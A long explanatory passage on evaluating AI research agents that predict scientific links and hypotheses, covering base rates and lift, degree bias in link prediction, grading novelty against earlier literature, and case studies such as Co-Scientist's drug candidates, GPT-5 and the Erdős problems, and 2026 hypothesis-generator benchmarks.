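Much-studied concepts often gain new links. Thousands of papers a year mention breast cancer, and any of them might connect it to something new, while a rare disease may go months without a single paper. Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024) point out in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree* that an easy way to make correct predictions is to link the best-connected concept in a network to everything it isn't linked to yet. Some of the difference in how many links concepts have comes from what scientists choose to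 study, not from nature. In protein interaction data gathered from separate small studies, the genes with the most publications also have the most known interactions, but this correlation mostly disappears when researchers test thousands of proteins systematically.

Related drugs or genes also often share links. If one anti-inflammatory drug relieves a kind of pain, a close chemical relative probably will too, and somebody will eventually publish the result. *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* (2025) describes a rule based on this idea, which scores how likely a drug is to treat a disease by adding up that disease's similarity to each disease the drug already treats. Such predictions can be useful to patients, but a specialist could usually make them without an AI agent.

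Generic terms are a problem both as predictions and as the B terms that connect A to C. Katukuri, Xie and colleagues (2012), in *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling*, trained a program to predict which medical concepts would begin to appear together in papers. Their main example is a link between prostate cancer and a protein called NF-κB inhibitor alpha. No Medline paper from 1991 to 1995 mentioned both, and 15 papers did over the next five years. But the six strongest B terms they list for this link include messenger RNA and ATP, which could connect prostate cancer to almost any protein because every living cell contains them.

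A trivial prediction can also count as a miss because, as Preiss and Stevenson note, some links are so obvious that nobody bothers to publish them.

### The lift of a billion predictions

Preiss and Stevenson's time-sliced test shows how much a lift can depend on what counts as a random guess. Their system made its predictions from Medline up to the end of 2005, and the answer key contained 1,193,495 new pairs from 2006 to 2015. These are the results with four of the filters from their replication tests:

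| Filter | Predictions | Hits | Hit rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms merged | 1,049,250,170 | 526,363 | 0.05% | 44% |
| 70 types removed | 386,952,997 | 268,327 | 0.07% | 22% |
| Five categories only | 243,218,893 | 190,072 | 0.08% | 16% |
| Busy connections cut | 131,199,050 | 213,193 | 0.16% | 18% |

The last filter, which builds on the second, removed a net 256 million further predictions but only about 55,000 hits, so roughly 0.02% of the discarded predictions had come true. Generic connecting terms seem to have added mostly misses.

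Preiss and Stevenson don't report a base rate to compare these hit rates with, so the calculation below is not theirs, although all its inputs come from their paper. If every eligible pair is equally likely to be drawn:

base rate = entries in the key ÷ eligible pairs

The simplest choice is to count every concept in the data as eligible. After merging synonyms, there are 484,924 concepts, which form about 117.6 billion pairs (n(n − 1) ÷ 2). The base rate is then about 0.001%, and the system's lift is 49.

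But most of those concepts don't seem to have been in the literature that the system read. Preiss and Stevenson report an average of 11,131 predictions per concept seen before the cutoff. Dividing the total number of predictions by this average implies about 94,300 such concepts, or 4.4 billion pairs. Counting only these pairs raises the base rate to 0.027% and lowers the lift to 1.9.

The paper doesn't specify whether A–C and C–A count as one pair or two. If the predictions and the key both list each order separately, the number of eligible pairs doubles, and so does every lift.

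| Eligible concepts | Eligible pairs | Base rate | Lift, synonyms merged | Lift, busy connections cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, order ignored | 117.6 billion | 0.0010% | 49 | 160 |
| All, both orders counted | 235.2 billion | 0.0005% | 99 | 320 |
| Seen before cutoff, order ignored | 4.4 billion | 0.027% | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Seen before cutoff, both orders counted | 8.9 billion | 0.013% | 3.7 | 12 |

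The same predictions can have a lift of 1.9 or 99, depending on whether the candidate pairs include concepts the system had never seen. The lower figure is fairer, because including unseen concepts gives the system credit for avoiding pairs it couldn't have predicted.

Lift also equals recall divided by the share of eligible pairs that the system predicts, which helps explain why the lower figures are so low. With order ignored, the system predicted 24% of eligible pairs and found 44% of the key, for a lift of about 1.9. A system that predicts 24% of the pairs can't have a lift above 4.2, even if it finds the whole key.

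These lower figures are still rough. Some entries in the key must involve concepts that first appeared after the cutoff, and excluding them would raise the lift of 1.9 to at most 4.2. The number of concepts is also uncertain. If the average counts each pair under both of its concepts, there were about 188,500 concepts, and the lifts with order ignored would be 7.5 and 24. Pairs that already had a direct relation should also be removed from the pool, but this would change little because the entire database has only 70 million relations.

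The comparison between filters is much more reliable. Cutting the busy connections multiplies the lift by 3.2 in every row, because both sets of predictions are compared with the same pool. An evaluator who can't decide which pool is right can still compare two agents, as long as both could have predicted the same pairs.

Designers of current tests face the same choice. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026) splits links between drugs and proteins at 2022 and tests only the later links whose drug and protein both appear in the training data. This pool is sensible for measuring lift, but it leaves out every drug that was new to the system. The paper returned the 1,199 later links that failed the condition to the training data, so the system learned from links dated after its cutoff.

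### Tests with as many true links as false ones

Many researchers don't score all eligible pairs. They mix true links with an equal number of false ones and ask a program to tell them apart. Suppose a program recognises 90% of true links and wrongly accepts 5% of false ones:

| Test | True links | False links | True links accepted | False links accepted | Accepted links that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
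| Balanced | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 50 | 94.7% |
| One true link per thousand | 1,000 | 999,000 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

The program is equally good in both rows. In the second, false links are so common that even a 5% error rate produces far more wrong acceptances than right ones. If s is the share of true links the program accepts, f the share of false links it accepts and b the share of all pairs that are true:

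share of accepted links that are true = s × b ÷ [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

The lift is lower in the balanced test (1.9) than in the realistic one (17.7) because even a perfect program can only double the base rate when half the pairs are true. Lifts therefore can't be compared between tests with different proportions of true pairs.

Katukuri and colleagues reported that their program was right 67% to 76% of the time after they had reduced the number of false links. In one version of their data, where a true link was a pair that appeared together in at least ten later papers, there were 50 false links for every true one. At that ratio, a program that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time. If their program recognised true and false links with 73% accuracy each, only about 5% of the links it accepted would be true. They also left out about 5.7 million pairs that later appeared together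 in a moderate number of papers. These pairs are probably the hardest to classify, and a real user would have to deal with them.

AUC, a ranking score on which random guessing gets 0.5, doesn't change with the proportion of true links, but it can still make a model look more useful than it is. *VitaGraph* (2025) reports that a neural network predicting links between drugs and genes had an AUC of 0.914 on an existing dataset, yet it never ranked the right answer first and put it in the top ten only 65% of the time. An AUC of 0.914 means that, on average, 8.6% of false links outrank a true one. With 10,000 false candidate drugs, 860 would rank above the true one, which is too many to test.

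A base rate applies only to the period it was calculated for. *THBKG* (Siu, Mudaliar and Cabrera, 2026) predicts which pairs of drug target and disease will advance from mid-stage to late-stage clinical trials within three years. In its training data, 22.8% of pairs advanced. In the later data used for evaluation, only 9.3% did, because some pairs hadn't yet had the full three years. A hit rate of 20% would therefore be below the base rate in the training data but more than twice the base rate in the evaluation data.

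### How much popularity explains

The usual way of choosing false links also rewards programs for preferring popular concepts, as Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*. Testers normally draw true links at random from a network's list of links, so they are 100 times as likely to draw a concept with 100 links as a concept with one. They make false links by drawing concepts directly, which gives every concept the same chance. The concepts in true links are therefore much more popular than those in false links, and a program can tell the two kinds of link apart by popularity alone.

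Aiyappa and colleagues compared 26 prediction methods on 90 networks of many kinds. One method, which multiplies the two concepts' numbers of links, had an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th. They then drew the false links so that popular concepts appeared in them as often as in the true ones. This method's AUC fell to 0.54, almost the same as guessing, and it ranked last. Other rankings also changed, with one neural network rising from 14th to 2nd.

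They also worked out how well the multiplication rule should do in theory. In many networks, the logarithms of the numbers of links roughly follow a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of that curve, and a concept's popularity gives no hint of its partner's, their formula simplifies to:

AUC = Φ(σ)

Here Φ(σ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below σ. If every concept has the same number of links, σ is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. The AUC rises to 0.84 when σ is 1 and 0.98 when σ is 2, so a program can do better by following a field's attention when that attention is more unequal.

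Zietz and colleagues developed a more careful measure for biomedical networks, which they call the edge prior. Their program picks two links at random, say A–B and C–D, and swaps the partners to get A–D and C–B. After many swaps, the original connections are mostly gone, but every concept has as many links as before. They repeat this to produce many shuffled networks. The edge prior of a pair is the share of these networks in which it is linked. Where shuffling would take too long, they use an approximation. For concepts with u and v links in a network of m links:

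edge prior ≈ uv ÷ √[(uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²]

An edge prior estimates the probability that a drug and a disease are linked, using only link counts and no medical information. In a network of 10,000 links between drugs and diseases, the prior is about 45% for a drug with 50 links and a disease with 100, but 0.06% for a drug with two links and a disease with three.

Zietz and colleagues hid 30% of the links in each of 20 networks from Hetionet, a collection of biomedical data, and used the edge prior to predict the missing ones. Its AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 networks, a score that a developer could publish as evidence that a system understands biology.

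The edge prior did much worse when the links it had to predict came from a different kind of research. When calculated on protein interactions drawn partly from the literature, it predicted interactions from systematic experiments no better than guessing (AUC about 0.5). It scored 0.59 for links between genes and the proteins that regulate them. This suggests that popularity predicts what scientists will report much better than what is true, although the two kinds of network may also record somewhat different things. Popularity is therefore likely to predict well under time slicing, which scores predictions against what scientists report. In a co-author network split at the start of 2018, where the later links came from the same process as the earlier ones, the AUC was 0.75.

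A system built to predict something else can also end up measuring popularity. Siu and colleagues write that an earlier model for predicting clinical progress mostly detected whether a drug target had been in trials before, not whether it suited the disease. They report better results for their own system, with the improvement coming mainly from pairs with no direct evidence linking target and disease. The ten target-disease pairs it ranked highest in each medical area advanced over four times as often as the rest. But they couldn't show an improvement for targets entering mid-stage trials for the first time, which they say people running a discovery programme would most want to predict. Only 170 of their 7,193 pairs involved such targets.

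### A ladder of baselines

An agent should therefore be compared with several simple methods, each of which uses a little more information than the one before. The results in this table are invented. Each method makes 1,000 predictions from the same pool, and the agent gets 120 hits.

| Baseline | How it chooses pairs | Hits | Agent's lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | draws from all eligible pairs | 1 | 120 |
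| Popularity | multiplies the two concepts' numbers of links | 60 | 2 |
| Shared neighbours | counts the concepts linked to both | 80 | 1.5 |
| Plain language model | answers the same request without the agent's tools or procedure | 100 | 1.2 |

A developer who reported only the first row could advertise a lift of 120. Only the last row is relevant to whether the agent was worth building, and its difference of 20 hits could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

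One hit in 1,000 random pairs is too few to estimate a base rate. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.6%, so the lift could be as low as 20 or as high as several thousand. If a computer can check the matches, the evaluator should draw millions of random pairs or calculate the rate from the size of the key, as in the Preiss and Stevenson example.

To measure popularity, the evaluator should count each concept's links at the cutoff, since today's counts include the links that the agent is supposed to predict. The evaluator can then score each pair with the edge prior instead of multiplying the two concepts' counts. Both methods rank pairs almost identically, but the edge prior also gives a realistic probability for each pair.

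**Counting shared neighbours** applies Swanson's pattern without the judgment. A plain count gives "patients" the same weight as "blood viscosity", so Katukuri and colleagues also use Adamic/Adar, which counts a shared neighbour with k links as 1 ÷ log k. This correction is mild. With natural logarithms, a neighbour with 20 links counts for 0.33, and "patients", which has 81,631 links in one text-mined network, still counts for 0.09. Another version uses 1 ÷ k, which gives the neighbour with 20 links about 4,000 times the weight of "patients". Zietz and colleagues found that Adamic/Adar scores did nearly as well as the edge prior even on shuffled networks, where the real connections were gone. The scores did much better on the real network, so shared neighbours carry some information beyond popularity.

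A plain language model can serve as a baseline. It should be the same model that runs the agent, with the same cutoff instruction and the same number of predictions. It shares the agent's training data, so this comparison also removes some of the advantage of leakage, but not all of it, because the agent's searches may help the model recall something from that data.

These methods produce pairs, while an AI agent may write full hypotheses. Mao's random template questions served as a baseline for written output in astronomy. Changing one term in each hypothesis can also produce a control. If the agent predicts that fish oil reduces Raynaud's attacks, the control could predict the same of another supplement that appeared in about as many papers before the cutoff. The judge model then scores both, with no label showing which is the control. Because the disease, the wording and the popularity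 of the supplement are nearly the same, a difference in hits is more likely to come from the agent's choice of fish oil. The control works only if nobody has already published a link between the other supplement and Raynaud's.

### Predicting thermoelectric materials

The best-known test of this kind outside medicine compared its predictions with random choice. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, looked for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. They trained a simple program to compute an embedding for each word from its contexts in abstracts about inorganic materials. They then ranked materials by how close the embeddings of their names were to that of "thermoelectric", leaving out materials that had already appeared in an abstract with that word or a related one.

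For the historical test, Tshitoyan and colleagues made predictions at 18 cutoffs from 2001 to 2018 and took the top 50 each time. On average, these were eight times as likely to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years as a random unstudied material. But most good thermoelectrics need a band gap, an energy range that electrons in the material can't occupy. Compared with random materials that had a calculated band gap above zero, the predictions were only three times as likely to be studied, so this elementary requirement accounted for more than half of the advantage. Tshitoyan and colleagues deserve credit for publishing both numbers. The press release from Berkeley Lab, where much of the work took place, gives the advantage over random choice as four times.

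A prediction counts as a hit in this test if a later abstract mentioned the material alongside a thermoelectric keyword, even if the material turned out to be useless. Some hits were clearly good, such as CuGaTe₂, which is now among the best thermoelectrics. It was in the top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009, about four years before a 2012 paper reported it as a thermoelectric. Two others in the top five took eight or nine years to appear in the literature, and two had not been studied by 2019.

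Papers missing from the collection may have inflated the score. Tshitoyan and colleagues searched by hand for the first 150 predictions from their full collection and found that 48 had already been studied as thermoelectrics in papers outside it. Some of the historical hits could likewise have been studied before the cutoff.

Physics calculations provide separate evidence that the program did more than pick popular materials. For the top ten predictions with available data, the average calculated power factor (a measure of thermoelectric performance) was 3.6 times that of the other candidates and 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics. Ten materials is a small sample, but these calculations don't depend on what scientists chose to study next.

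A 2026 review, *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning*, still calls the study the "defining demonstration" that such programs can reveal unstated properties of materials. The most informative follow-up is *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023), which repeated the test with a 2001 cutoff and then replaced most of the text with information about who had worked on what. Its program takes random walks from a property to a paper that mentions it, then to an author or material in that paper, then to another paper, and so on. It predicts the materials that tend to turn up on the same walks as the property. Its hit rate, averaged over three properties, was about twice that of the original method.

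The program clearly beat the original method even when its walks ignored authors and followed only the materials and properties that papers mentioned together. This version is close to the shared-neighbours baseline, so the 2019 result would have looked less impressive against a fairly simple method than it did against random choice.

Information about authors helped most with Covid-19. Sourati and Evans predicted treatments and vaccines from literature published before 2020 and counted a prediction as a hit if someone registered a clinical trial for it. After a year, 36% to 38% of the predictions using author information were hits, compared with 10% for the method based on text. These hits are little evidence that the drugs worked, because they only show that experts decided to try them. Sourati and Evans say their models succeed by predicting scientists' own predictions.

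They then reversed the program so that it favoured plausible materials far from the researchers who study a property. These predictions came true less often and, for most properties, later. Yet in the cases they examined, predictions moderately far from those researchers had higher average scores on theoretical measures of merit than the discoveries scientists published. The scores don't come from experiments, and for diseases they rely on a rough indicator, how close a drug's targets lie to the disease in a network of proteins. For Covid-19, none of the predictions furthest from those researchers came true during the study, so a time-sliced test would have counted them all as misses.

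## Checking that a confirmed prediction was new

A hit shows that a later paper matches a prediction, but earlier papers may match it too. Evaluators try to keep old findings out of the answer key. Kostoff's critique of LitLinker showed how easily old findings are included when the search of earlier literature is too narrow.

Old findings also distort comparisons with random guessing, because an agent that reads papers is more likely to repeat them than a random guesser is. Suppose an agent gets 12 hits from 100 predictions and 100 random pairs get 8, a lift of 1.5. If a search finds earlier papers behind five of the agent's hits and one of the random hits, each list has seven new hits left and the lift falls to 1. The evaluator therefore has to search equally hard for earlier papers behind both lists. With hundreds of hits, the evaluator can check a random sample instead, but a small sample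 gives only a rough estimate. If 6 of 30 sampled hits are old, the 95% interval for the share of old hits runs from about 8% to 39%.

### Four grades of novelty

| Grade | What the check finds | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Published and cited | earlier papers contain the idea, and reviews or specialists refer to it | none for discovery |
| Published but overlooked | an earlier source contains the idea, but reviews and specialists don't mention it | for finding it |
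| Unpublished but obvious | no earlier source, but specialists give the same answer to the same question | for a correct prediction, with little for insight |
| New | no earlier source, and specialists don't think of it | for a discovery, if it is true |

Finding overlooked work can be more valuable than making a minor discovery. If a forgotten result suggests a treatment, it helps patients as much as a new result would, and it already comes with some evidence. The developer should get full credit for the search, provided the announcement describes it as a search.

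Obviousness is the hardest grade to assess, because almost any correct idea looks obvious once explained. The evaluator should ask several specialists who haven't seen the agent's answer for their five best hypotheses each on the same question. If many of them name the agent's idea, it was obvious. This test works only until the answer is published.

Many claims are only partly new. For example, an agent may propose a new drug for a target that researchers have already tried to hit in the same disease. The evaluator should therefore grade the novelty of each part of a claim separately.

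### Searching for earlier work

Google's Co-Scientist proposed drugs for liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. One of them, the cancer drug vorinostat, illustrates several steps of the search.

1. Split the claim into its parts, such as the drug, its target, the disease and the group of patients, and search for each combination.
2. List every name. Vorinostat is also called suberoylanilide hydroxamic acid, or SAHA. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2015), in *Suberoylanilide hydroxamic acid suppresses hepatic stellate cells activation*, found that it suppresses the activation of cells that drive liver scarring. Their title contains neither "vorinostat" nor "liver fibrosis".
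3. Search broader terms. Vorinostat belongs to a class of drugs called HDAC inhibitors, which change how tightly cells pack their DNA. *Epigenetics in Liver Fibrosis*, a review from 2020, dates the first study of such drugs against liver scarring to 1999.
4. Search full texts, because an idea may appear only in a discussion section or a supplementary table. Then follow the citations to and from the closest papers.
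5. Search patents, preprints, trial registries and theses.
6. Translate the terms and search in other languages, using national databases such as China's CNKI.
7. Limit every search by date. In a time-sliced test, the limit is the cutoff. For a claim made today, it is the day the agent produced the claim. Patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, so one filed before the cutoff may show that somebody already had the idea even though the agent couldn't have read it.
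8. Give the closest results to a specialist, and ask for an earlier version of the idea instead of a novelty rating.

Even a search that finds no earlier version of an idea can't prove that the idea is new, so the evaluator should publish the search's queries, databases and dates. The agent's own search is not enough. For example, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* acknowledges that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and may miss important earlier work behind paywalls.

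### Copied ideas in AI-written research

The last step in the list comes from Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They asked 13 experts in language processing to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of the documents for the study, using software by Si and colleagues. Four were examples from an earlier study by Si and colleagues, in which experts rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. The other ten were sample papers from the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system meant to carry out whole research projects.

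The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers point for point). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Only papers available by April 2024, when Claude's training data ended, could count as sources. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the source paper's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

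Source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Counting cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the source authors, the total was 18 (36%). Only two documents were rated completely original. The confirmed cases included two of Si and colleagues' four examples and three of Sakana's ten. One confirmed case described an existing way of measuring a language model's uncertainty but renamed its parts, so that a "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". Reviewers in the earlier study, who were asked to rate novelty, had not noticed this.

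People told to look for plagiarism may see too much of it, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. The experts may also have missed some sources. A more serious weakness is that the study included no human-written proposals. Human researchers also reuse methods without knowing it, so we can't tell how much worse the AI system was.

Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether software could detect copying in place of the experts. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and asked two models to identify the copies. The table gives the share the models caught.

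| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a paper search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when they were given the original alongside it, so the main difficulty was finding the original. Two other tools, the academic search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism checker Turnitin, detected copying in none of the 36 proposals they were tested on. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the test couldn't measure how often the models would mislabel an original proposal as a copy.

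An evaluator can correct for missed copies in the same way as for a judge model's errors. Suppose a checker catches 51% of old ideas, raises no false alarms, and flags 20 of an agent's 100 hits. Then about 39 of the hits are probably old (20 ÷ 0.51), and about 19 of those passed as new. An evaluator can measure the checker's catch rate by planting ideas known to be old among the agent's claims.

Sakana's AI Scientist needs a few starting ideas from its user. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) supplied two that were not new. The system labelled both as novel, along with all ten ideas it generated itself, although at least two of those ten were well known. One was micro-batching, a standard way of training a model on small portions of data. The system checks novelty by running up to ten rounds of searches, with up to ten results each.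 Beel and colleagues attribute the errors to its reliance on keyword matching.

That can't be the whole explanation. One starting idea was "e-fold cross-validation", a way of testing models with less computation. The AI Scientist wrote a paper on it that did not cite existing papers using exactly that name, even though the search engine it used had them. The test covered only one research topic, and in earlier trials the system had sometimes labelled ideas as not novel.

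Both studies used models from 2024, and current ones search much better. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compares four systems, including a second version of Sakana's, but it relies on automated reviews. Gupta and Pruthi's results suggest that an automated reviewer could easily miss a copied idea unless it had the source paper.

### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Its head holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium, usually of one species. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, spread by exploiting phages. One family, the cf-PICIs, makes its own heads but no tails. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how different bacterial species had come to carry nearly identical cf-PICIs.

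The biologists put this question to Co-Scientist after their experiments had given them an answer but before they had published it. Its top-ranked hypothesis, that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages to enter more kinds of bacteria, matched their answer. Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they deliberately chose a question they had already explored. This was a replication test with an important improvement, because the model couldn't have read the answer in a published paper.

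Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* contrasts the two days that Co-Scientist took with the "most of a decade" that the biologists had spent, and describes their result as "unpublished, known only inside his lab". The result was unpublished, but an important part of the reasoning behind it had already been published. The biologists' own paper, He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025), *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, credits their earlier work with showing that cf-PICIs make their own heads and pack their own DNA into them, so they need only tails from a phage. It also describes as well known that tails largely determine which bacteria a phage can infect. The blog post *Ay Ay Ay AI* says the lab already knew that phages supplied the tails and was puzzled by the wide range of hosts.

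The missing step was that the tails could come from phages that infect other species, a fairly short step for somebody who knows the earlier work. He et al. write that they had formed this hypothesis before they began the experiments. Much of their paper shows the mechanism, in which the heads leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside.

Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the biologists' decade is misleading because Co-Scientist only produced a hypothesis, while the biologists also had to test theirs. According to Imperial College London's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, the team discovered cf-PICIs only in 2023, so they must have spent most of the decade on the wider topic.

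*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes the mechanism as unpublished at the time, which is in effect the developers' reply. This answers the charge that the system copied the result, but not the charge that the result was easy to arrive at. The hypothesis probably falls between "unpublished but obvious" and "new". Asking phage biologists outside the lab the same question would have helped to show which it was closer to. Co-Scientist's other suggestions may be better evidence of novelty. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report that some of its top five hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

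### Co-Scientist's drug candidates

The geneticist Gary Peltz and his team at Stanford asked Co-Scientist for hypotheses about liver fibrosis and epigenomic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without altering the genes themselves. It suggested three types of drug, including HDAC inhibitors. The team tested the HDAC inhibitor vorinostat, which reduced scarring in small lab-grown liver tissues.

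Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, write that vorinostat "had not previously been considered for treatment of liver fibrosis", but in the next sentence they cite an earlier study in cells and two in rodents that supported its use. *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option*, a review from December 2024, describes another cell study of vorinostat, from 2021. The general idea of using HDAC inhibitors had therefore already been published and cited, and the most that can be said for the novelty of vorinostat is that earlier work on it had been overlooked. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that one of the effective drugs had appeared in only "a handful of papers" on the disease.

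Co-Scientist may still deserve credit for picking the right overlooked idea. Two of its three suggestions worked, while both targets Peltz chose from the literature failed. But three picked at random from these five candidates would include both successful ones 30% of the time.

The candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia were also partly old. Binimetinib, which strongly inhibited most of the leukaemia cells tested, had already been tried in patients with this disease in a phase II trial, with limited success. A search of trials is the natural way to find this. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* discloses the trial but says that Co-Scientist proposed a different use. The trial treated patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment or come back, whereas Co-Scientist suggested giving the drug as part of first treatment. That use may be new, but experiments on cell lines can't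 test it. They tested whether binimetinib acts on leukaemia cells, which was the older part of the claim.

A figure caption in the same paper describes another candidate, KIRA6, as "completely novel", but the text reports that researchers had already explored its target in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6, and that Co-Scientist itself rated the idea's novelty as moderate. Splitting the claim gives a known target and an apparently new drug for it, which fits "moderate" better than "completely novel".

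The author manuscript of *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* described "three novel epigenetic modifiers" for liver fibrosis and a "groundbreaking" hypothesis about cf-PICIs. The version in *Nature* drops both adjectives. This may only reflect journal style, and the published abstract still calls the system's hypotheses "demonstrably novel".

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which Bloom's site listed as "open" only because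 he didn't know of a solution. Weil soon deleted the post.

This is a clear case of published but overlooked work. GPT-5 was useful because it found papers that even the person who runs the site hadn't known about, and announcing them as ten forgotten solutions would have been accurate. The case is also good evidence that language models can help search for earlier work, provided someone runs the search before announcing a discovery.

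Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years earlier. An evaluator who used these status changes as an answer key would count the older solutions as new discoveries.

OpenAI handled a later claim better. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that when OpenAI announced the disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture in May 2026, it published remarks by outside mathematicians, including Bloom. Specialists who know a problem's history are well placed to recognise an old solution.

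### What laboratory confirmation adds

An experiment can test whether a claim is true, but not whether it is new. Vorinostat would have had the same effect on liver tissue even if a hundred papers had already recommended it. Laboratory results can still support a prediction that no later paper has tested, or show that later papers were wrong about one.

Laboratory tests can also make an agent's successes look less original than its full list of proposals. Suppose an agent proposes 40 drugs, of which 20 already have some published support. If half of those 20 work in the laboratory but only one in ten of the others do, ten of the 12 successes will be drugs that already had support. A developer who reports only the successes will therefore tend to report the least novel part of the list. Grading the novelty of every tested candidate before the experiment avoids this, because the candidates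 that fail are graded too.

Readers should also check what the experiment confirmed. A caption in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes all of the system's hypotheses as verified in the laboratory, although the text reports that several drugs had little or no effect. The results for KIRA6 were also mixed. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, and that of the non-cancerous control cells at 180 nanomolar. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug slowed the control cells at a lower concentration than it did those two lines.

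## What tests of current AI research agents have found

In 2026, the developers of three AI hypothesis generators tested their systems against later literature, and all three headline results need correcting. Tao and colleagues reported at least one hit on 72% of topics. Choi (2026) reported in *ShadowMiner v1* that later papers matched 39% of a system's hypotheses. *DiscoveryRSI* reports a hit rate of 6.3% for the developers' own model, compared with 2.5% for GPT-6 and 2.3% for Claude Opus 5. Results can't be compared across the three tests because each defines a hit differently.

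### A hit on most topics

Tao and colleagues' system, Continuous Knowledge Metabolism, reads papers on a machine learning topic in two-month batches. After each batch, a language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) updates its notes on the topic and generates roughly three hypotheses, for a total of about 17 over six batches. The baseline is a plain prompt that gives a model all the papers at once and asks for hypotheses.

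The system had a hit on 36 of 50 topics, but only 5.8% of its hypotheses were hits. Most of the difference comes from the number of guesses, as the earlier calculation showed. The table adds the expected results for a single guess and for equal numbers of guesses:

| Method | Hit rate per guess | Guesses per topic | Expected share of topics with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System, one guess only | 5.8% | 1 | 6% |
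| System, as tested | 5.8% | 17.3 | 64% |
| Plain prompt, as tested | 3.0% | 13.7 | 34% |
| Plain prompt, as many guesses as the system | 3.0% | 17.3 | 41% |

With equal numbers of guesses, the expected results are 64% and 41%, a much smaller gap than the reported 72% and 30%.

Tao and colleagues defend the topic-level figure by arguing that a researcher wants at least one good idea per topic, but the researcher could not tell which of the 17 ideas was the good one. There is better evidence that the system outperformed the plain prompt. The system's hit rate was higher on 29 topics, lower on nine and equal on 12 (p = 0.006), though no person checked the judge model's decisions.

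Some of the papers that Tao and colleagues used for scoring may have been in Gemini's training data. In their main text, they rule out memorisation because the scoring papers came out after the training data ended, but in an appendix they claim this only for "the bulk" of those papers. They say the training data ended before the second quarter of 2025, but the scoring period starts in January 2025. Of the four hits they display, two match papers from January 2025 and one matches a paper from February 2025. The fourth matches a paper from February 2026, which can't have been in the training data.

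The reported lead times are also misleading. Hits came an average of 404 days before the matching paper, counted from the date of the literature the system had read. But a hypothesis dated March 2024 came from a model released in 2025, which could have learned in training about research done later in 2024. The plain prompt presumably had the same advantage, so this affects the comparison between the two methods less than it affects the lead times.

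### Matches that a second judge rejected

ShadowMiner, from the South Korean company Inforience, turns AI papers into a network of methods, tasks, datasets and known problems. It then looks for gaps in the network, such as a method that nobody has tried on a dataset that similar methods use. One of its rules adapts Swanson's A-B-C pattern. A language model, GLM-4.7, then writes hypotheses based on the network and the gaps.

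ShadowMiner produced 103 hypotheses on nine topics, and Choi scored them against about nine months of papers published after a cutoff of 1 January 2026. The cutoff was safely after the release of GLM-4.7, which came out ten days earlier. OpenAI's o3 read up to five papers for each hypothesis, voted three times on each paper, and found a match for 40 of the hypotheses.

Several checks reduce that number. Apart from the first row, each row of the table applies one check to the original 40.

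| What counts as a hit | Hits | Share of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Any match found by o3 | 40 | 39% |
| Leaving out a paper with a wrong date | 39 | 38% |
| Matching paper has a reliable first public date | 27 | 26% |
| ShadowMiner's own reviewers had labelled the hypothesis new | 25 | 24% |
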